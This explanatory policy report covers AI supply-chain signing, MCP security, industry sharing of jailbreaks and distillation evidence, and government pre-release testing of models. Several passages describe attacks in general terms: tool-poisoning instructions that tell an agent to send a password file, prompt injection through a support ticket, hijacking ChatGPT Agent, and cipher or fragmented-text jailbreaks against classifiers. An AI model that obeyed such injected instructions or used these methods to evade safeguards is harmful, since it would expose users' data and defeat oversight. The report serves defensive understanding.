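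CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format. In practice a developer and a user would go through these steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one.
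2. The software lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
3. The developer publishes the model, with the signature in a separate file.
4. The user downloads both and tells her software whose signature she expects. The software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to that developer.
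5. Her software hashes the files on her own disk and compares the results with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

Anyone who steals a private key can sign whatever they like with it. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the free signing service Sigstore, describes a way to avoid long-lived keys. The developer's training system proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry, provided somebody is watching the log.

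| What happened to the model | Result of the user's check |
|---|---|
| Somebody changed one weight after signing | Fails, because the hash no longer matches |
| Somebody changed a file and its hash in the manifest | Fails, because the signature no longer fits the manifest |
| An attacker signed his own version under his own name | Fails, if the user specified the real developer |
| A rogue employee signed a model in the company's name | Passes, but the public log shows the signing |
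| An attacker poisoned the training data before signing | Passes |

A valid signature proves who released a model's files and that nobody has changed them since. It can't expose problems the model already had when the developer signed it, and CoSAI acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee that the model performs well, treats people fairly or resists attack. CoSAI advises developers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. Developers can also sign further claims, such as a test score or the name of a training dataset. Such a claim may still be false, but the signature identifies who made it, so customers can stop trusting them if it is.

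CoSAI overstates the benefit of signing, however, when it says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious website altering a model. Many people run a quantized copy instead of the files the developer signed. Somebody else has compressed this copy by storing each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Compression changes every hash, so the original signature can't verify the copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove that the copy came from the original.

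An outsider could check a copy by repeating the compression and comparing the results. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of one common type of compressed model, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of those 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the process exactly. The file format has no field for some of the required information, and the gaps aren't evidence that anyone tampered with the copies. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on one common type of processor.

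So better record-keeping would close much of this gap. It would not catch a model that its maker designed to misbehave only after compression, because repeating the compression honestly would produce the same harmful copy.

Evidence of adoption comes almost entirely from publishers. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI's paper. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried signing models automatically as people upload them, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking signatures at download is still manual. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three other sites before OMS existed. There are no published figures on how many users check OMS signatures or how many altered models those checks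 have caught.

### Connecting agents to tools

CoSAI's guidance on agents focuses on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed for connecting AI agents to outside tools such as databases and email. A server sends the agent a list of its tools, described in ordinary language, and the model reads the descriptions to decide which tools to use. In an attack called tool poisoning, a malicious server can hide an instruction in a description, such as one telling the agent to send the server a password file before doing anything else.

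CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists 34 numbered threats in 12 categories. Seven come from the design of MCP, and eight are known threats that take a different form or get worse with MCP. The other 19 are conventional failures, such as stolen login tokens and excessive permissions. A company that already manages access carefully has therefore done much of the work of securing MCP.

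Researchers showed that instructions hidden in a customer support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to expose private tables in a database from Supabase, a software firm, when the tool had direct access to the database. In May 2025, a flaw at Asana, which makes project-management software, allowed data to cross between customers and affected up to 1,000 organisations.

CoSAI recommends limiting what each tool can access, isolating it from the rest of the system, verifying servers cryptographically and keeping logs. It warns developers not to give a tool broad powers on the assumption that the model will use them properly. Asking a person to approve each action is a weak defence, because people who see many requests start approving them without reading them.

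It is hard to tell who follows this advice, and no figures exist on how many organisations have changed their systems because of it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Molloy and Wampler, 2025) summarised it for the AI Alliance, another industry group, but Molloy is also a leader of the CoSAI workstream that wrote it. By mid-2026, the GitHub repository for CoSAI's agent workstream had 120 stars, which work like bookmarks, and the supply-chain repository had 54. These numbers are small for a coalition of this size, though a security team can use a paper without starring it.

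### MITRE's catalogue and the agencies' guidance

CoSAI mostly describes defences. Security teams can look up attacks on AI in ATLAS, a free catalogue from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE started ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and other organisations, and modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and links them to countermeasures and case studies, including PoisonGPT. A bank that builds its own chatbot can go through the list and check whether it would notice each technique.

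Public case studies depend on someone being willing to speak openly, so in October 2024 MITRE and more than 15 other organisations started a scheme for sharing AI incidents in confidence. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing it to the participants. This gives victims more reason to come forward, but outsiders can't judge the quality of the reports, and there is no public count of them.

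NVIDIA launched a newer group with similar aims, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026. It began with nearly 40 companies, but not Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. A week later, the alliance had more than 120 members and proposed a confidential exchange for AI incidents and near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs argues that near misses would be the most valuable part. When an agent tests a boundary and fails, there is no flaw to patch and the attempt gets no news coverage, so other companies running similar agents never hear of it. The exchange was still a draft when the alliance announced it, and without Google, Anthropic and OpenAI it would miss much of what happens inside the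 leading laboratories.

National cyber agencies have also issued joint guides. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA led the release of *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. It covers design, development, deployment and operation, and its advice to developers already included publishing hashes or signatures of their model files as soon as training ended. The NSA and its partners followed in April 2024 with *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run models built by others, and in May 2025 with a guide to protecting training data. Advice on AI in industrial control systems came out in December 2025, and the guidance on agents in spring 2026.

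The agencies have no product to sell and can draw on intelligence about hostile states, so their priorities are informative. But they draft mostly in private, so readers can't see which evidence or objections shaped a recommendation. They also tend to say what to do without saying how. The 2023 advice on signatures, for example, was of limited use to a small company until free software such as OMS could produce them. All these guides are voluntary, and the agencies have published no figures on how many organisations follow them. CISA's 2025 playbook is meant instead to get companies to report AI incidents to the government.

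By 2026 practitioners were complaining of too much guidance. Ten respected bodies might offer ten definitions of "AI risk", according to GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). CoSAI, NIST and five other organisations formed MOSAIC in April 2026 to agree on common terms and coordinate their plans. CoSAI had set out to fix the same fragmentation two years earlier, but its own papers had since added to the amount of guidance.

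### Do the large firms write the rules for themselves?

When CoSAI launched, Peter Wood, chief technology officer of the recruitment firm Spectrum Search, warned that large companies might write security rules that served their own interests. In ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety*, he argued that such rules could also shut out start-ups that couldn't afford to comply. He wanted the coalition to be open about how it worked.

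CoSAI's rules give some protection against this. A company with nine employees can pay $2,600 for the same vote that Google has. Board members promise not to bring patent suits against anyone for implementing an approved specification, and the board is not allowed to declare one company's product the official version. But the large firms can pay people to write drafts and attend meetings, and they hold most of the leading positions. Employees of Google and Cisco chair the governing board, and employees of IBM and Anthropic chair the technical committee.

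The signing paper is an example of this influence. Mihai Maruseac of Google, who helped edit it, leads the project behind OMS, the format it recommends. Another editor works for NVIDIA, and one section of the paper is NVIDIA's favourable account of its own experience with OMS. The sponsors were in effect recommending their own work. Still, a start-up would lose little by adopting OMS, which is free, accepts keys from any source and doesn't tie users to one company's service. The paper also explains why it recommends OMS over several alternatives.

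The conflict of interest was more direct with MCP, because Anthropic created the protocol, sponsors the coalition and co-chairs the technical committee. The paper still attributes seven threats to the protocol's architecture and design decisions, which one would not expect if Anthropic were protecting its product.

CoSAI also has no power to make anyone comply. The signing paper carries a notice that it is not on the path to becoming a standard, and the MCP paper is still labelled "draft". To become an OASIS standard, a CoSAI specification needs three statements from users, a special majority of the board, a public review and the consent of OASIS members. Wood's fear about start-ups would become more serious if regulators or large customers began to require what the papers recommend.

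There is better evidence of a gap in the topics the sponsors choose. The charter names model theft first among its examples of AI security risks, but none of the six publications that CoSAI (2026) lists for its second year is devoted to it. The drafting process largely meets Wood's demand for openness, but the rules don't require sponsors to disclose their own incidents or security practices.

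## The Frontier Model Forum's private channel between AI companies

Because CoSAI drafts in public, companies need another place to discuss a jailbreak that still works or an attack in progress. The leading developers use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share certain security information with one another in confidence.

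### What the members share, and what they may do with it

The agreement applies only to matters specific to the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a working jailbreak or a way to poison training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they got in and what traces they left.
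- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

If Microsoft's staff find a series of role-playing requests that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, they can send the text to the other five companies. Engineers there can try it on their own models and build a filter against it. Governments, outside researchers and other AI companies don't receive the text.

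Such a report can also reveal how a company's filters work or what its next model will be able to do, so the agreement restricts what recipients may do with it. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, including testing models, detecting intruders and planning for incidents. For example, a company may turn a rival's jailbreak into training examples to close a known safety gap, but it may not use those examples to improve its model's programming. The brief doesn't explain how anyone would notice a breach, which would happen inside the recipient's own laboratory.

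### What the first year produced

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus infects cells might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. The May brief adds that the shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies.

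Neither document gives the number of reports, names the companies that contributed, or describes any case or fix. The page on information sharing in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* has no figures either. Readers can't tell from the Forum's account whether the channel has carried five useful reports or a thousand.

### Pooling evidence of copying

The best-documented use of the channel became public on April 6, 2026, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In adversarial distillation, also called model extraction, an outsider trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers against the developer's terms of service. Companies commonly use ordinary distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of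 their own models.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. OpenAI had already told Congress in February that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract answers from American models. According to Aesop Academy (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

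Those figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A single account may therefore look ordinary, and the campaign becomes visible only when someone connects many accounts. If the copier also uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the campaign. A payment card or network address that Anthropic has linked to copying could help Google find the same customer. The press reports don't say whether the companies exchange such details or only describe the copiers' methods.

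The White House science office issued a memo on curbing distillation in April, and both chambers of Congress took up bills on the issue. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a later proposal, from October, for NIST to write guidance on the problem. There are no public figures on how many accounts the companies closed because of a rival's tip, or on whether copying has declined.

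The companies have both commercial and security reasons to stop others from copying their models. One person told Bloomberg that US officials estimate that copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, objects that American companies are describing a widely accepted technique as theft. Although the technique is ordinary, it is not ordinary to open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around a supplier's terms. The security argument is that a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This argument is most convincing when the copier publishes the student's weights, because nobody can then recall them.

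Sharing accusations also puts innocent customers at risk. A small company that sends many automated questions for a legitimate product could lose access to three leading suppliers at once, without knowing that one had warned the others.

### What competition law allows

US antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or organise certain boycotts. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce it, said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to be a problem. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that they meant technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, customers or business plans. The text of a jailbreak fits well into this category of technical material.

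Evidence of distillation fits less well, because much of it comes from customer records. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that companies could face prosecution for sharing large amounts of user data or information that they use to set prices. The legal risk also depends on what companies do with the evidence. If Google receives a tip and investigates the account itself, it is still making its own decision, whereas an agreement among three companies to cut off the same customer looks more like a boycott.

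The companies have had little official guidance on what collaboration antitrust law allows. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024 and only began consulting on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). A company can ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months, which is too slow during an attack. Ten days after Bloomberg's report, a journalist asked the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division about the distillation effort. He declined to discuss it but said such collaboration was "certainly something that we monitor in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

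In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt good-faith sharing about serious AI security risks, including model theft and distillation, from antitrust law. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Companies would have to prove that they qualified for the exemption and notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. The government would keep those notices from the public (PolicyRisk, 2026), so only officials would learn more about the collaboration. Senators sought to pass an AI antitrust exemption as part of the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026).

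Antitrust officials doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect large companies from new competitors. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said that his company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

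Much of that dispute concerned broader coordination, including a joint slowdown in AI development, which comes much closer to restricting competition than sharing a jailbreak does. The 2014 statement seems sufficient for jailbreaks, but the companies have a good case for clearer guidance on customer records, which the agencies could provide without an exemption. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for roughly this on the Forum's behalf in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

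### Why rivals share, and why they hold back

In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published an economic model of this kind of arrangement, in which a company's risk of a break-in depends on both its own security spending and what other companies share with it. They found that sharing lets each company reach the same level of protection for less money, but that without a further incentive, each will try to benefit from the others' work and contribute nothing.

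An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose companies A and B each want 10 units of protection, and half of the security work each company does is useful to the other if it shares the results.

| Who shares | Work A does itself | Work B does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Only A | 10 | 5 |

When both companies share, each does 6.7 units of work and gets 3.3 from the other. If B stops sharing, A has to do all 10 units itself, and B gets 5 of them. B therefore saves money by not sharing, even though sharing costs it nothing. A then gets nothing in return, so it will probably stop too, and both will be back to doing 10 units each.

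Six companies that deal with one another regularly can discourage free-riding by cutting off a member that never contributes. The Forum also requires members to show that they intend to contribute to its work. However, rivals can't easily tell whether a company that reports nothing is withholding information or has found nothing.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2005, with a model in which companies also compete for customers. In it, sharing more information leads companies to invest more in security, and vice versa. Companies benefit more from sharing when customers can easily switch between products, and larger companies benefit more than smaller ones. Leading chatbots are close substitutes, so by this model their makers would benefit a great deal from sharing. Nobody outside the Forum has the data to test whether members have cut or expanded their own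 security research since 2025.

A company's incentive to share also depends on the type of information. If Google fails to stop someone from copying its model, the copier can use Google's answers to build a cheap product that takes customers from Anthropic too, so Anthropic gains by helping Google stop it. An embarrassing jailbreak in Google's model might send customers to Anthropic, unless the public blames the whole industry. Companies probably have the least incentive to report a capability of concern, because rivals would learn how far an unreleased model has progressed.

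The channel therefore probably works best against distillation and worst for dangerous capabilities. Distillation is its best-known use, which is consistent with this, but that is weak evidence because the Forum keeps the other cases secret.

### How much secrecy the channel needs

A collection of working jailbreaks would be as useful to criminals as to the Forum's members. If it leaked, every company with a vulnerable model would have to respond at once. Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to share information, because they have less reason to fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

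These are good reasons to hide the contents of reports, but the Forum could publish annual figures without helping anyone attack a model. It could give the number of reports, how many members contributed, what share led to a change and how long the changes took. Members could inflate the count with trivial reports, and a low count could mean either that there was little to report or that companies were holding back. The figures would still help show whether the channel was active. The Forum already accepts that different information can go to different audiences. In March 2025 it proposed making some results of biological safety tests public, sharing some with trusted experts and keeping some within the company.

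Outside evidence matters because the Forum wants governments to rely on its channel. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing arrangements instead of creating new ones. That may be good advice, since trust takes time to build, but Congress has only the Forum's own claim that this arrangement works.

The channel also leaves out many developers whose models face the same attacks. Members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that they have a record of safety work. Just Security notes that the members do not include SpaceXAI or any start-ups or smaller companies. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, but in June Meserole still counted six members. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working on OpenAI's model can try it on one from a start-up that never received the warning. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI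 Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies already fear that an antitrust waiver for joint work on safety standards would strengthen the largest firms.

Chinese developers are outside the channel too, and some are the targets of its work on distillation. Anthropic is unlikely to send its latest jailbreaks to a company it accuses of fraud. Yet a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is just as dangerous in a Chinese model. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so a warning is most useful to them before release. The Forum could send outsiders a general warning about a type of attack without the text of the jailbreak itself, though this would help them less.

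### A proposal to bring in the government

Competitors can check whether their own models share a dangerous ability, but they can't protect a power grid from it. In June 2024 O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a process for warning the people who can. They interviewed 66 experts and adapted the procedure that researchers use for software flaws:

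1. A developer or outside researcher finds evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into industrial control systems. The finder tells the model's developer and a central coordinator, preferably a government office.
2. The coordinator checks the report, judges how serious it is and passes it to the agencies responsible for that kind of risk.
3. The agencies bring in others who can help. For a biological risk, they might ask companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers' requests more carefully. For a cyber risk, they might use the model itself to find and fix flaws in critical software.
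4. The public learns about the ability later, after these defenders have had time to prepare.

No patch can permanently remove an ability from the world, because other developers will eventually train models that have it. The process only gives defenders a head start, which requires that attackers either don't yet know about the ability or can't access a model that has it.

The proposal largely overlaps with the Forum's third category, and O'Brien and colleagues named the Forum as one of three bodies that could develop a common language for the reports. The main difference is that the reports would go to the government. Meserole's testimony gives some support for this. He said that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model followed a trend visible for nearly two years, and that policymakers' awareness of it had been low. By then the Forum's agreement had covered such abilities for more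 than a year. He saw this as a reason to improve existing channels, including those that many developers already have with the government, but it is at least as good a reason to make officials regular recipients.

A government coordinator would bring problems of its own. The government might want to use a reported ability for spying. Many of the experts interviewed also thought that current definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague, which could lead to the flood of trivial reports that the Forum fears and also discourage reports from companies that weren't sure the law protected them. The proposal was also meant to build on mandatory reports under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Finally, a coordinator can only pass on what somebody has found, and a developer that tested its model badly would have nothing to report. O'Brien and colleagues assumed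 that reliable tests for dangerous abilities exist and will improve.

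## Government institutes and independent evaluators testing companies' models

The British and US governments already receive some of the technical detail that AI companies otherwise share only with one another. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the companies' consent and report their findings to the companies' engineers. In 2026 US officials also began to influence when companies could release a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic invited private evaluators into their offices.

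The arrangement dates from 2024, when the US institute signed voluntary agreements with both companies to test models before and after release. NIST said the institute would also work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements. That November the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. Jailbreaks also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. The testers were mostly assessing a nearly finished product at that stage, but by 2025 they were helping to fix one.

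### What the institutes found in 2025

Both companies described this work on September 12, 2025. The main US example in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) is ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI's team had early access, which helped them understand how the system was built, and they attacked the released version in July.

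The team found two new conventional software flaws. At first they thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and got past those protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Someone who knew only conventional security might well have dismissed them, and OpenAI credits the discovery to the team's combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents.

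The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request in an area instead of just one. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's code, changed how it enforced its rules, or further trained its classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers. Some of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful material in or out unscreened.

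Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers. The company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists attacks that used prompt injection against the classifiers, requests disguised by ciphers, and harmful text broken into innocent-looking pieces. The testers also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic patched the prompt injection flaws but did not say how long the repairs took. For one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, whereas a patch might have stopped only that jailbreak.

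The testers had far more to work with than any customer:

| What they received | From whom | What it let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Models with safeguards removed | Both companies | Develop an attack on the bare model first, then adapt it to each defence |
| Prototypes of unreleased safeguards | Both | Find weaknesses before anyone relied on them |
| Internal rules on forbidden content | Both | Aim at the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests |
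| Details of how the safeguards were designed | Both | Start from the likely weak points |
| A record of known flaws | Anthropic | Look for variants of weaknesses already found |
| The written reasoning of the monitoring models | OpenAI | See why a monitor caught or missed something |
| Live classifier scores | Anthropic | See whether a change brought an attack closer to success |
| Testing with account bans switched off | OpenAI | Keep trying after the system had flagged them |

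The public received much less information. Neither company published a working attack, which seems right, but neither reported how many hours the institutes spent or what share of attacks succeeded before and after the fixes. UK AISI's own statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST (2025) did the same two weeks later.

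The companies being tested wrote the only detailed account of the results. They chose the examples, and readers can't know about any flaw they left out. But both institutes recommended the posts to the public, which they would be unlikely to do if the posts misrepresented their work. The account of ChatGPT Agent is also specific enough to embarrass OpenAI. It is better evidence than the Frontier Model Forum has given for its private channel, because it links a specific flaw to its fix.

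### Why inside knowledge finds more

When a jailbreak fails, an outside tester usually can't see why. The model may have refused, or a classifier may have blocked the request or the answer. Without knowing which, the tester can't tell what to change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has to get past three defences and any given trick has a 1 in 20 chance of beating each one. An outsider who varies everything at once needs all three defences to fail together, which takes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 attempts on average. A tester who can switch the defences on and off needs about 20 attempts to beat each one, or 60 in all, and can then combine the three tricks. If the company closes an account after 50 blocked attempts, the outsider will also need about 160 accounts.

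Real attacks don't combine as neatly as in this example. A cipher that fools a classifier may also confuse the model into giving a useless answer, and the tester has to start again. Still, the example shows why the institutes could do in weeks what might take outsiders much longer. Classifier scores help for a similar reason. If a new wording lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, the tester knows to continue in that direction, even though both versions failed.

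The institute's access and skill also make the results harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that malicious users, who lack both, would have had much more trouble reaching some of the failures the testers found. A long list of flaws from such a test therefore doesn't mean that a product is easy to attack. But a company that follows Kerckhoffs's principle will still want to fix them, since a former employee or a thief could give attackers the knowledge they lack.

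Testing from outside gives a better idea of what a stranger with an account can do, and it draws on more people. In Anthropic's experience, public programmes that pay people to report flaws bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems. Outside testers also don't depend on what a company chooses to show them.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can study the model without the developer's permission. CAISI has done this with Chinese models, although the published results concern ability more than security. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. In July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier. Officials learn from such tests how soon an ability will be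 available to everyone, including people who remove the safeguards.

### Are safeguards getting harder to break?

There is some evidence that OpenAI's safeguards improved in 2025. By the end of the British institute's work with the company, finding a universal attack on the complete system took sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many warnings while developing one. An ordinary user who did that would probably lose their account before finishing the attack. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

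This describes one company's biology safeguards over a few months, during which experts were pointing out weaknesses in them, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general are outpacing attacks. Biology may also be easier to guard than hacking, where a defender checking a company's network and a criminal attacking it ask for much the same help. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reportedly bypassed safeguards meant to stop Anthropic's Fable 5 from performing certain cybersecurity tasks.

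Showing a trend would require running the same test on successive models and recording the time and skill each break-in took. OpenAI has since moved towards that kind of reporting. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluators disclose which system they tested, what access and resources they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, and how they checked the results. The 2025 posts were much better at disclosing the system, access and resources than at explaining how evaluators drew out the system's abilities and checked the results.

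### Washington begins to decide on releases

Until June 2026 the US government's testing was voluntary and mostly produced advice. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that, under the order's third section, national security agencies were to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and then design a framework through which developers could voluntarily submit unreleased models.

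Under the executive order, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The order did not authorise a compulsory licence, and Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to limit access to two new Anthropic models. Fable 5 was open to the public, and Mythos 5 was a restricted version of the same model. In an unpublished letter, the department required Anthropic to get a licence before making either available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable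 way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* attributes the export controls to the reported discovery at Amazon. Officials worried that people could use the unguarded model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things and that defenders did them routinely, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made that point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the controls.

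A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Those are reasonable requests, but the two sides negotiated them in private, and another company can't tell from them what it would have to do to keep its own model on the market.

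The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter reportedly relied on rules about military and intelligence uses, but the department didn't tie its order to any particular prohibited use. A Harvard Law Review essay examines whether export law covers outputs a model has not yet produced, and considers other powers the government might have used.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. No one had formally compelled OpenAI, but it had just seen its main rival lose its newest products overnight. OpenAI said it didn't want such an arrangement to become the normal way of releasing models, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The delay was about twelve days, much less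 than the order's 30.

These events could damage the testing. In 2025, when testers found a way around Anthropic's safeguards, engineers fixed them without customers noticing. In June 2026, a broadly similar finding led to a worldwide shutdown. The Amazon researchers weren't government testers, and officials say they tried persuasion first. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which gave the order. A company that fears losing its product over a jailbreak has a reason to share less with CAISI, and the best results of 2025 depended on companies sharing a great deal with it.

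### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. There is a good security argument for keeping part of it secret. Agencies may have built some of the problems in its hacking test from flaws or methods they know through intelligence work, and publishing those problems would help attackers. It would also let developers train a model on the answers, or adjust it to score just below the level that triggers a review. Even some people who wanted firmer rules saw value in the test. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the test a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order.

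The objections to secrecy are mostly about the procedure. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute needed such sharing to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's prototypes, as described above. Most laboratory staff don't have security clearances, as *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes, so the people building a model may not know the rules for releasing it.

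In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that without public rules, an administration could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, or let one political party use a new model before an election while refusing the other. It could also demand changes to what a model will say, and nobody outside would know. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center is a progressive think tank that opposes this administration on much else. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes a law that would let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

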